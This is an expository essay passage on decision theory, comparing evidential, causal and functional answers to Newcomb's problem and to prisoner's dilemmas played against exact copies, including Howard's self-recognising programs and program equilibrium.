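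In terms of *a* and *b*, Lewis's condition is that *a* − *b* exceeds 0.001. The level of trust doesn't matter, because taking the thousand adds exactly $1,000 whatever the partner does. In the standard game, defecting adds 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the level of trust does matter. Strictly, Lewis's proof covers only prisoner's dilemmas in which defecting always adds the same amount, though the two ways of reasoning clash in the same way in the others.

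If the partner falls short of the threshold, everyone agrees on taking the money. Above it, Lewis thought that people should take the same position on both puzzles. Someone who takes one box because people who do so usually get the million has the same reason to cooperate with a partner who thinks alike. Lewis himself took both boxes and defected, and he called the act "ratting" because he considered it rational. His proof therefore doesn't settle which act to choose, but it makes the question hard to dismiss as science fiction. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez for arguments that the two puzzles differ significantly.

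The predictor could be the player herself. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on an earlier book by Ahmed, someone swallows a pill that stops memories from forming for a few minutes, then faces an open box containing $10 and a closed box. The experimenter says that she faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill. If she took only the closed box then, it now holds $1,000 for her favourite charity. If she took both, it is empty. This doesn't have to be true, as long as she reasonably believes it. With these sums, an average reliability above 0.505 is enough to favour taking only the closed box, and she might well think she is more consistent than that from one day to the next.

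### Leslie's double

Lewis's replicas led the philosopher John Leslie to the opposite conclusion about what to do. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), he imagines crossing a plain to what looks like a gigantic mirror, pushing a hand against it and feeling flesh. The universe turns out to be symmetrical and deterministic, and the flesh belongs to his double. If Leslie kills a bird with a stone, his double kills another. Leslie doesn't cause the second death, because the double's own arm throws the stone, but he can ensure it by throwing his own stone. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is just as good as causing for getting things done.

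Leslie then puts himself opposite a computer replica so exact that the screen looks like a mirror. Each has one button for confessing and another for not confessing. If both confess, each gets a thousand minutes of freedom, and if neither does, each gets a million. If only one confesses, that one gets a million and a thousand minutes and the other gets none. Leslie puts out his tongue, bites it and waves his arms anticlockwise, and the replica does the same. He thinks it would be foolish to confess after that on the slim chance that the replica fails to match him at the last moment.

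Leslie argues against dominance by imagining that the replica is replaced with an actor who watches the prisoner and copies him, with an occasional slip. The payoff table is unchanged, and confessing still earns a thousand extra minutes whatever the actor does. But it would be a mistake to confess for that reason, because the actor's move depends on the prisoner's. Leslie thinks the replica's move is tied to the prisoner's just as reliably, so dominance fails there too. A causal decision theorist can agree about the actor, whom the prisoner influences, but not about the replica. The comparison will persuade only someone who already thinks that a reliable link between the moves matters whether or not it is causal.

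Leslie also applies the point to poor replicas. He still wouldn't confess if irregular voltage made the computer go wrong 8 percent of the time, and he thinks it makes no difference whether the errors come from the voltage or from a crude model of him. Nozick had presumed that everyone would take both boxes if Newcomb's predictor were right only 60 percent of the time, but Leslie says he wouldn't. With prizes of a thousand and a million, Jeffrey's formula supports one-boxing, since 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.5005. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the formula favors defecting, because a matching probability of 0.6 gives defecting an expected value of 2.6 and cooperating 1.8.

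Leslie doesn't count every correlation. Suppose a gene causes both a serious disease and a liking for cigarettes. He allows that a smoker may quasi-cause his identical twin to smoke, but denies that he quasi-causes the twin to have the gene or the disease. Behaviour can quasi-cause similar behaviour, but not whatever made the behaviour similar. This would deal with Nozick's man who chooses baseball for fear of his father's gene. It also departs from Jeffrey's formula, which counts anything that an act makes more probable, including diseases. Ahmed keeps the formula and argues that people who know their own desires would learn nothing further about their genes from the act.

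The word "ensure" suits the symmetrical universe, where the double cannot fail to throw, much better than it suits a human partner. If two people make the same choice 60 percent of the time, neither ensures the other's choice, and Leslie himself calls such correlations "simply non-magical behavioural similarities under another name". The case for cooperating with an ordinary partner therefore rests on the conditional probabilities, as it did before anyone spoke of quasi-causing.

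### Ahmed's defence

Ahmed defends the evidential view without appealing to any special relation between copies. On this view, an option should be judged by what it indicates, whether as a cause or as a symptom. Ahmed argues that players can treat their own choices as clues because decisions are as open to outside influence as digestion is. They don't come from some part of a person that affects the world without being affected by it. If shared influences shape two people's decisions, each person's decision is a clue to the other's.

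Ahmed's fullest defence is his 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, the book's fourth chapter goes through several supposedly realistic Newcomb problems and accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where neither cooperating nor defecting is obviously wrong. So he needs other cases to show which theory to trust. Weirich's (2015) review of the book describes one, which Ahmed calls Betting on the Past. Alice believes that her choices are free but that earlier events determine them. She must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take the second bet.

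| Alice's winnings | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the second bet | $1 | −$10 |
| She takes the first bet | $10 | −$1 |

The first bet leaves her $9 better off than the second would, whether the proposition is true or false, and she can't change the past, so causal decision theorists take it. But if she takes the first bet, the past evidently didn't cause her to take the second, so the proposition is false and she loses a dollar. If she takes the second bet, the proposition is true and she wins a dollar. Ahmed thinks she should clearly take the second.

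Alice's winnings rank in the same order as a player's scores in the prisoner's dilemma, with the past in place of the partner. The second bet corresponds to cooperating, and by the threshold formula she should take it if she is more than 10/11 sure that the past fits her choice. The example is powerful because few people would happily make a bet they expect to lose when they could make one they expect to win. Weirich gives the causal reply that if Alice takes the first bet and loses a dollar, she would have lost ten dollars by taking the second. Anyone who finds that reply convincing about a copy will probably find it convincing here too.

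Ahmed accepts the dominance principle only where the states are probabilistically independent of the options. Causal decision theorists require only causal independence, so Weirich concludes that appealing to the principle can't settle the dispute.

According to Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, the best-known argument for the evidential view is that people who follow it predictably do better in problems like Newcomb's. If a thousand pairs of copies play the standard game, those who cooperate get 3 each and those who defect get 1 each, and everybody, including the defectors, can see this in advance. Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to do what everybody knows will do better on average.

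Schwarz objects that such comparisons are fair only if everyone faces the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which known causal decision theorists choose from a five-star menu, while known evidential decision theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal decision theorists eat better, but that is no evidence for their theory. Similarly, a cooperator whose copy cooperates can get 3 or 5, while a defector whose copy defects can get 0 or 1, so by causal standards the cooperator had better options.

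Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, attacks the argument with a game in which evidential decision theorists do worse. A player sees how a coin has landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon who can't see the coin, but has predicted her plan, then guesses how it landed. With Weatherson's payoffs, an evidential decision theorist says "up" for heads and "down" for tails, so the demon learns how the coin landed, and she averages 42. Someone who follows Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory says "up" either way, which gives the demon no information, and she averages 127. Most of the difference comes from a payoff of 400 when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses tails. If that payoff were less than 60, the evidential decision theorist would do better. Weatherson takes this to show only that defenders of evidential decision theory can't coherently rely on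 who gets rich, not that the theory is refuted.

In the game against a copy, the argument from riches adds little, because its averages of 3 and 1 are the values that Jeffrey's formula already gave to cooperating and defecting. Someone who doubts that those values should guide her choice has the same reason to doubt that the averages should guide it.

The evidential view also has the awkward consequence that a person should sometimes pay to avoid learning something. In an exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Newcomb's predictor threatens to reveal what is in the closed box unless the player pays £100,000. Suppose the predictor is right 95 percent of the time. If the player sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor has probably foreseen that, so she can expect about £51,000. If she pays and then takes only the closed box, she can expect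 £850,000. By Jeffrey's formula, then, she should pay. A defender can answer that seeing the contents would change the player's evidence, and that different evidence can make a different act rational. But the player already knows that after looking she would think it best to take both boxes, whatever the closed box contains.

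## The causal view: expect the same choice and defect anyway

Causal decision theorists can accept every probability in the evidential calculation and still reject its conclusion. They expect a copy to match them and defect anyway, because nothing a player does in her own cell causes what happens in the other. Lewis defected for this reason, and Joyce (2016), in *Causal decision theory*, writes of an opponent called Twin, "What you do won't affect what Twin does".

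### Holding the copy's move fixed

In one of the classic statements of the view, Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a rational person weighing a major decision asks, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. The resulting formula differs from Jeffrey's in one place. Jeffrey weights each score by the probability of a state given the act. In the causal formula, as Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, present it, anything the act can't influence keeps its unconditional probability:

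U(act) = P(state 1) × score in state 1 + P(state 2) × score in state 2 + …

The states must be facts the player can't influence, such as the copy's move. An act's effects still count, so a student who thinks studying would help her pass has a causal reason to study.

Let *x* be the player's credence that the copy cooperates. With the standard payoffs,

U(cooperate) = 3*x* + 0(1 − *x*) = 3*x*

U(defect) = 5*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*.

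Defecting is better by 1 + *x* points, which is at least 1 and at most 2. The player doesn't need to know *x* to see that defecting is better, but she will have some opinion about *x*, and that opinion will shift as she deliberates.

| Credence that the copy cooperates | Causal value of cooperating | Causal value of defecting | Advantage of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
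| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose she starts out evenly torn and thinks the copy is too. As she leans towards defecting, she should expect the copy to lean the same way, so she moves down the table. The advantage of defecting shrinks but never disappears. Causal reasoning isn't always this stable. In a story that *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* retells, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for him there, so the more the man leans towards one city, the better the other looks.

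Once she has decided to defect, she expects the copy to defect too and expects to score 1. She knows they would each have scored 3 by cooperating, and she would be delighted to hear that they were both about to do so. She would sign a binding agreement to cooperate if she could, but the game only lets her cooperate or defect, and she thinks cooperating would leave her with 0 instead of 1.

In the second row of the table, the causal value of defecting is 3, although she is certain that anyone who defects against an exact copy scores 1. The causal value is an average over the moves the copy might make, not a forecast of her score. Most of it comes from the case where she defects and the copy cooperates, which she is sure won't happen. The two figures agree only when *x* is 0. A causal decision theorist will say that she wanted to compare two acts, not predict her score, and that a fair comparison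 holds everything else fixed.

Gibbard and Harper hold this view even when the predictor in Newcomb's problem is infallible. A critical paper, *Two-boxing is irrational*, doubts that ordinary English conditionals work that way. "If I had got up at 6am, I would have gone to bed at 10pm" can sound true of someone who always gets eight hours' sleep, even though getting up can't affect an earlier bedtime. Similarly, "if I had cooperated, so would my copy" can sound true. The paper doesn't pursue this objection, because Gibbard and Harper can stipulate which reading they mean. But they then need another reason to base a choice on that reading.

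Nozick argued for defecting by imagining a friend who can see the copy's sealed choice and wants you to score as high as possible. She will want you to defect whether she sees "cooperate" or "defect", so you know her advice without hearing it and might as well take it. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, think the usual causal dominance principle is false and give counterexamples to it, but they still take both boxes, on a principle that ties rational choice to getting the most actual value. An evidential decision theorist can answer that the friend knows something you don't. If the copy is exact, a friend who sees "cooperate" also knows that you are about to ignore her advice, so the only players who ever follow it are those whose copies have defected.

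Nozick was less settled than Lewis. He favoured taking both boxes, but he thought the puzzle had force only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, note that he came back to it in 1974 and again in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*, which gives some weight to both the evidential and the causal formula. Against an exact copy, cooperating is ahead by 2 points on the evidential formula, and defecting is ahead by 1 + *x* on the causal one. Someone who weighted them equally would cooperate at any *x* below 1. To defect at every value of *x*, she would have to give the causal formula more than two thirds of the weight.

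### If defecting is so clever, why do defectors end up poorer?

Cooperators against copies get 3 and defectors get 1, which invites the objection that defecting can't be rational if defectors do worse. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981) answers the same objection about Newcomb's problem. Lewis argues that people who take both boxes never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't in their box when they chose. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Defectors against copies can likewise say that they never had a choice about the score of 3.

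Lewis concluded that his opponents didn't have to accept this moral. He imagined a predictor who instead leaves a million only for people who make the choice that is irrational by evidential standards. This story contradicts itself, because once the predictor convincingly announces a million for some choice, that choice becomes the rational one by evidential standards. So a predictor can openly reward choices that causal decision theorists call irrational, but not choices that evidential decision theorists call irrational. Lewis called the result a standoff because each side can consistently keep its view of the money.

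A less fanciful version of Newcomb's problem supports the causal view. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes one prediction for everybody. Participants learn that either 80 percent or 20 percent of people like them take one box, but not which. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if one-boxers are the majority and nobody's if they aren't. A participant who considers herself typical, and who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, should be 80 percent confident that most people choose as she does. So by Jeffrey's formula she should take one box. Yet in either case, everyone who takes both boxes leaves with exactly $1,000 more than everyone who takes one, even though the two-boxers expected to be poor and the one-boxers expected to be rich.

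In the evidential calculation, 90 percent of people cooperate in one town and 10 percent in the other. If everyone plays a neighbour, both sides can claim that their choice earns more money.

| Average score | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| In the more cooperative town | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| In the less cooperative town | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Both towns together | 2.46 | 1.72 |

Defectors do better in each town, but cooperators do better overall, because most of them live in the town where neighbours cooperate. Neal accepts that cooperators can do better overall when people from several groups each play within their own group. He still thinks one should defect, because a player can't control which group she is in. That seems right for towns, since cooperating doesn't change where a player lives.

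It is harder to call the cooperators lucky when the opponent is an exact copy. A defector can happen to live in a cooperative town, but a defector's exact copy will also defect. Only someone who cooperates can have a copy that cooperates, so having one is not a separate piece of luck.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, offers a way to test how much this matters by asking which decision theory a policymaker should teach a whole population to make people as well off as possible. In Newcomb's problem, the best theory to teach depends on whether the theory a person follows helps to cause the prediction. Let Δ be the increase in the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing when a person follows causal rather than evidential theory. With an accurate predictor, people taught causal theory end up richer if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large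 one, which is 0.001 for the usual sums. If the predictor uses only age and education, teaching people a new theory doesn't change the predictions, so Δ is 0. If the predictor can detect the theory itself, Δ may be close to 1.

Sjölander's agents act independently, so he doesn't model copies, but his test is easy to extend to them. If the lesson comes before the copying, it shapes both players, and they score 3 each instead of 1 if they learn to cooperate. If only one player gets the lesson, after the copying, the other plays as before, and the one who learns to defect gains a point or two. A causal decision theorist can accept both results. She would take a course in cooperating before anyone copied her, because the course would cause both choices, but she denies that this gives her a reason to cooperate now. The causal reply to the taunt is therefore consistent, but its defenders have to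 accept the awkward conclusion that a rational person would choose to become less rational before meeting her copy.

### Managing the news

Lewis also complained that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". He thought evidential decision theorists choose acts because those acts give them good news about things the acts can't change. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem is a poor way to prove it, and they offer a harsher case.

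John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before that, he goes through two rounds in a cell, with his memory erased in between. In each round a light flashes, and 90 percent of the time it shows green for heads and red for tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to flash red in any later round, however the coin landed. He now sees red, doesn't know which round he is in, and is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red.

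If John doesn't pay, he should be 90 percent confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, the light in front of him may be one that he rigged himself, which makes it weaker evidence of tails. In a version where the two flashes differ in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason after memory loss, paying lowers his confidence that he faces torture to about 87 percent. By Jeffrey's formula, he should therefore pay, as long as he minds torture much more than losing a dollar. But paying doesn't affect the coin, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. The case doesn't depend on the memory loss either. Isaacs and Levinstein mention a variant with twins who are both sure that they will choose alike.

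This is good evidence against Jeffrey's formula as a general rule, but much weaker evidence against cooperating with a copy. If every John pays, there is as much torture as before and less money, whereas if every pair of copies cooperates, everybody scores 3 instead of 1. Isaacs and Levinstein also note that functional decision theorists take one box without managing the news. Their formula has the same form as the causal one and differs only in what it counts as under the player's influence. So a player could reject Jeffrey's formula because of John's case and still have a reason to cooperate.

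Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, objects more narrowly that evidential decision theorists manage the wrong kind of news. On his view, an agent should attend to news that an act would make things worse and ignore news about how good things were before she acted. In the game against a copy, a player who cooperates gets the good news that her copy is cooperating, which she should ignore. She also learns that cooperating earned her 2 points fewer than defecting would have.

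### Learning the copy's choice first

On the evidential view, it is sometimes worth paying not to learn something, such as what is in Newcomb's box. Whether this is also true when playing against a copy depends on what the copy knew. Suppose a guard offers to tell the player what her copy has chosen before she chooses herself. If she listens, she should then defect on both theories, whatever she hears. Let *x* now be the probability that the copy cooperated, given that she listens. Listening is worth 1 + 4*x*. Refusing and then cooperating is worth 3, provided that the two still choose alike. So by Jeffrey's formula she should listen if *x* is more than one half.

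Perhaps the copy chose with no idea that such an offer might come. The player was about to cooperate, so she can be confident that the copy cooperated. She listens, defects and probably scores 5. In this case she welcomes the information, but the offer has also given her an input that the copy lacked, so the two are no longer exact copies.

Now suppose both players knew from the start that one of them would get the offer. The copy could work out that a player like itself would listen and then defect, in which case it would defect too, and listening would earn the player about 1 point. If the copy instead predicted a refusal and cooperated, refusing would earn 3 points, so the player should be willing to give up nearly 2 points to stay ignorant. A causal player would never give up points for that, since she will defect whether or not she listens.

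Isaacs and Levinstein are fairly lenient about this sort of ignorance. A player who pays not to see into Newcomb's box is paying for a kind of commitment, because she foresees that her later self would make what now looks like a bad choice. John gets nothing for his dollar, since no later decision depends on it. The player who refuses to hear about her copy is more like the Newcomb player than like John. It is still strange to pay to avoid a fact instead of simply disregarding it, but she is guarding against her own inability to disregard it.

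### Realistic predictors and ordinary strangers

Much of the appeal of taking one box comes from the predictor's uncanny accuracy, so Neal describes a less accurate predictor who could exist today. This predictor sorts people into categories and uses data on how often people in each category have taken one box. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and diet. The predictor is right 80 percent of the time and may have seen church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A participant can't tell which of many shared influences connects her choice to the prediction.

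Neal argues that if she knew what the connection was, she should take both boxes, just as people who enjoy smoking should smoke if they know that a lesion, not smoking, causes cancer. Since this holds for every possible connection, he thinks it also holds when she doesn't know which one is real. Ahmed rejects that last step because learning the connection would change her evidence, and therefore the problem she faces. Neal's realistic detail makes the causal verdict feel more natural, but his argument still relies on the kind of reasoning Ahmed disputes.

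Neal applies the same analysis to the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Sue are embezzlers with the same payoffs as Lewis's prisoners. Each can cancel a $1 million payment to the other and take $1,000 for herself instead. Neal thinks they should both cancel. He considers the problem impersonal because Sue's choice predicts Alice's no better than it predicts the choice of Mary, another embezzler of the same type.

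He also works out when the two theories would disagree about Alice. Suppose she knows as much about people like herself as if she had watched *n* of them, half of whom cooperated. If she treats her own choice as one more observation, the probability that Sue matches her is (*n*/2 + 1)/(*n* + 1). When the payoffs are a thousand dollars and a million, evidential reasoning favours cooperating as long as *n* is below about 1,000. With the standard payoffs, it favours cooperating only if the probability of a match is above 5/7. That probability is already down to 2/3 at *n* = 2, so a player who had watched just two people, one of whom cooperated, should defect under either theory.

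None of this settles what to do against a copy. Neal calls the dilemma impersonal because the other player doesn't model anyone in particular, but a copy does.

### Doubt about which copy one is

Neal comes closer to that case when he asks how a predictor could be right 99.99 percent of the time. He thinks the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, and he assumes the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell itself apart from the original. So while deliberating, a participant should give equal credence to being the real person and being the simulation. Lewis had suggested replicas as predictors without mentioning that he might be one himself.

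This changes the causal calculation, because a simulated participant does influence what goes into the box. If she is real, taking one box loses $1,000. If she is the simulation, it puts $1 million in the box for the real participant. The expected gain is

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

So the causal theory also favours taking one box, provided that the simulation cares what happens to the real person. If it cares only about itself, its choice makes no difference to anything it wants. The chooser should then decide as if she were real, and causal reasoning again favours taking both boxes.

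That condition separates Neal's case from a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Call the copies Left and Right, and suppose neither can tell which she is. Whether the player is Left or Right, defecting adds 1 + *x* to her own expected score. Since each cares only about herself, she still defects by the causal formula, even without knowing which copy she is.

If both players cared only about Left's payoff, cooperating would be better instead. A player who turned out to be Left would still gain 1 + *x* by defecting, but one who turned out to be Right would reduce Left's payoff by 4 − *x*. With even odds of being Left or Right, cooperating is better by 1.5 − *x* on average, which is positive for every possible *x*. Neal's participant and her simulation are in this position because both deliberate but only one gets the money.

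Neal doubts that a simulation could coherently not care about its original. He argues that who "I" am changes from minute to minute, so someone with no concern for a person who closely resembles her would have no reason to care about her own future self either. If he is right, and the same is true of copies who each have something to win, a player could hardly avoid caring about her copy's score. She would then have a causal reason to cooperate, but the payoff table would no longer describe what she wants, so the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

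## The shared-procedure view: one computation settles both choices

If two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, add 6288 and 1048, both will display 7336. Neither display affects the other. They agree because both machines work out the same sum, which has only one answer. Yudkowsky and Soares think that something similar connects the choices of two copies. A decision procedure has one output for given inputs, so when two copies run it on the same inputs, that output determines both choices.

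They call this connection subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on it. Even if both calculators are pink, no such dependence connects their colours, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris. Causation counts as a special case, since a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. The matching sums don't require a common cause, such as Spohn proposed for the two players. All calculators on Earth share some history, but human and alien calculators would also agree if the two species had discovered arithmetic independently, on opposite sides of the universe.

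### Twins that cannot act differently

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose essay prompted Soares's *notes on can you control the past*, describes a version of the game that makes this connection hard to ignore. An AI system plays with a perfect copy of itself. Both are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and they are in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard and some markers. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and each cares only about its own money. If both send, each gets $1,000,000. If both take, each gets $1,000. If one took while the other sent, the taker would get $1,001,000 and the other would get nothing, but that can't happen unless something malfunctions.

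Both twins write the same thing on their whiteboards. Carlsmith imagines offering one twin ten million dollars to make the two boards differ. The twin will fail, however whimsical its plan, because its copy has the same plan. He thinks it would be crazy to defect against such a copy, and he objects to the figures that causal decision theorists use. Suppose a twin is 99 percent sure that its copy will take the thousand. The causal formula then gives an expected value of $10,000 for sending and $11,000 for taking. But a twin that sends should expect a million, not $10,000, because its copy is certain to send too. Causal decision theorists can reply, as before, that their formula is meant to compare acts, not to forecast what a twin will get.

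Carlsmith describes the twin as controlling its copy from a distance. Soares prefers to say that neither controls the other and that the procedure they share governs both. Suppose one person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result. Later, someone else tests whether 1331 is prime, which includes checking whether 7 divides it. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet, even though both people relied on the same fact.

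### Running the rule on a copy

Functional decision theory has a formula of the same shape as the evidential and causal ones:

F(act) = P(state 1 if the procedure outputs the act) × score in state 1 + P(state 2 if the procedure outputs the act) × score in state 2 + …

The player supposes that her procedure, given her present inputs, has a certain output. She changes everything that depends on that output and leaves the rest of her picture of the world alone. The slogan in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Soares and Levinstein, is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." Against a copy, with the standard payoffs, the reasoning goes like this:

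1. The player notes that her choice will be the output of a procedure, and that her copy is running the same procedure on the same inputs.
2. She supposes that the output is "cooperate". She then cooperates and so does the copy, while the payoffs and the locks on the doors stay as they are. She scores 3.
3. She supposes that the output is "defect". Both then defect, and she scores 1.
4. Since 3 is more than 1, she concludes "cooperate". This conclusion is the procedure's output, so the copy reaches it too.

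In steps 2 and 3, a causal decision theorist would change only her own move, while an evidential decision theorist would change everything that correlates with it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) places functional decision theory between the evidential view, which makes large changes to the player's picture of the world, and the causal view, which makes minimal ones.

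The case for cooperating doesn't require a perfectly reliable copy. Suppose a fault reverses the copy's choice with probability *m*. Cooperating is then worth 3(1 − *m*) and defecting is worth 1 + 4*m*, so cooperating is better if *m* is below 2/7. The choices then match with probability above 5/7, which is also the evidential threshold. The two theories agree here because the shared procedure is the only reason the choices match.

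Collins objected that a player who expects mutual cooperation will immediately want to defect. A player who follows the functional rule won't, even if she is certain that her copy is cooperating. She can imagine herself defecting only by imagining that their shared procedure gives a different output, and then the copy defects too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the dominance argument to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They add that every decision theory has its own version of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed.

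### Cooperating after seeing the copy's move

Under this rule, the player also responds differently to the guard who offers to reveal the copy's choice, which an evidential decision theorist may pay to avoid. Suppose again that the copy expected the offer and worked out how the player would respond. If she would cooperate on hearing "cooperate", the copy can score 3 by cooperating. If she would defect on hearing it, the copy would score 0 by cooperating, so it defects and both score 1. A functional decision theorist therefore listens and cooperates, even though she could score 5 by defecting once she has heard "cooperate".

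William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, attacks this feature of the theory with a harsher example. A player must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there after predicting that the player would take the right box, and left a note saying so. Under functional decision theory, the player should take the left box, because if her procedure had output "left", there would almost certainly have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks that someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to should take the better one.

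Soares answers this kind of objection by denying that the better option exists. If the predictor is accurate, he argues, defying the prediction is impossible. He grants that a critic may call this a plain mistake about the world, and it looks like one when the player can see the bomb. But in the ordinary game neither copy sees the other's move, so a player can cooperate with a copy and still decline to take the bomb.

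### When choices match without a shared procedure

The evidential and functional theories disagree about the player who doesn't know whether she and her neighbour come from the town where 90 percent of people cooperate or the one where 10 percent do. If local habit explains the difference and her neighbour uses a different decision procedure, changing the output of her own procedure changes neither her town nor her neighbour's choice. She thinks the two towns are equally likely, so under the functional theory her neighbour has a 50 percent chance of cooperating whatever she does, and she should defect.

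| Opponent | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Cooperate (3 against 1) | Defect (ahead by at least 1) | Cooperate (3 against 1) |
| Neighbour from the same unknown town | Cooperate (2.46 against 1.72) | Defect (3 against 1.5) | Defect (3 against 1.5) |

*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives an example in which acting on every correlation is expensive. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking her for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she will refuse. The letter arrives. If she pays, that proves the house is sound, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. It only affects the circumstances in which such letters arrive,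 so both causal and functional decision theorists refuse.

MacAskill thinks functional decision theory is wrong to make the choice depend on whether a predictor runs something like the player's procedure. Suppose Newcomb's predictor relies on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor runs nothing like the player's procedure, so a functional decision theorist should take both boxes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts the same conclusion for a predictor who goes by eye colour. MacAskill replies that the appeal of taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked. He also imagines a simple physical sign that gradually becomes more like a thinking predictor. At some point, a tiny change in it would have to reverse the right choice, which he finds implausible. An exact copy runs the player's own procedure, so it is far from any such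 borderline, but most real opponents are not.

### Howard's self-recognising programs

The programs in Howard's tournament can read each other's code, so they can check directly for a shared procedure. MIRROR compares its opponent's code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. This avoids a problem that arises when two programs each try to simulate the other before choosing a move. Each has to simulate the other simulating it, so neither ever finishes.

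A program can compare another program's text with its own without containing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on forever. Howard does this by writing the program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the other program's first part matches the quoted passage, and that the rest is that passage in quotation marks. Any text that passes both checks is identical. His working version, in the programming language BASIC, has eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines that store them as data, and a line to mark the end. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar trick to let a decision procedure refer to its own output before that output has been computed.

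In Howard's field of five MIRRORs and five defectors, each program plays nine games, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Program | Points against MIRRORs | Points against defectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 4 × 2 = 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 13 |
| Defector | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 9 |

With the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, each MIRROR would total 17 and each defector 9. MIRROR takes no risk against these programs because it never cooperates with one that defects against it. A lone MIRROR among nine defectors would score 9, the same as each of them.

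Howard admits that MIRROR is fragile. Adding extra spaces to one line, and to the stored copy of that line, creates a new type that recognises itself but not the original. If two of the five MIRRORs have the extra spaces, those two score 10 each and the other three score 11 each, because the two groups defect against each other over a difference that has no effect on how they play.

His remedy is to compare only the subroutine that each program uses for the prisoner's dilemma. The programs can differ in everything else, and can even keep records of earlier games, provided they don't consult them when playing this one. This also answers the complaint that two identical programs are really a single player, with no game between them. Soares similarly says that two people who share the part of themselves that makes this decision can both cooperate, even if they would draw completely different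 pictures on a whiteboard.

Later work relaxes the requirement of identity further. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs that can read each other's code, where neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Some programs in this literature search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with them, and cooperate if they find one. When two of these programs play each other, a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem implies that both find the proof. Other programs simulate the opponent and copy its move, but with a small probability they cooperate without simulating, so the chain of simulations eventually stops.

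### Reading code is a causal route

In all these contests, a player's program affects what her opponent does, because the opponent reads it. A causal decision theorist could therefore submit MIRROR when the other players do too. She doesn't have this reason to cooperate with a copy in a separate cell, because her choice doesn't affect the copy's.

Howard mentions a variation that makes this problem worse. One could write two different programs, P and Q, that recognise and cooperate with each other although neither recognises a copy of itself. If P met another P, both would defect. Cooperation in the tournament therefore comes from the ability to recognise a suitable opponent rather than from the programs being identical.

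A defender can say that reading code only lets MIRROR detect that its opponent is the same, which copies in cells already know. A version of MIRROR written to defect at the last moment would have different code, just as a player who planned to do so would have a copy with the same plan. So the two cases support similar inferences about the opponent. But MIRROR's opponent would have responded to a change in MIRROR's code, while the copy in the other cell can't respond to anything the player does. Howard's result therefore doesn't show whether the copy would have acted differently if the player had.

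### When two systems run the same procedure

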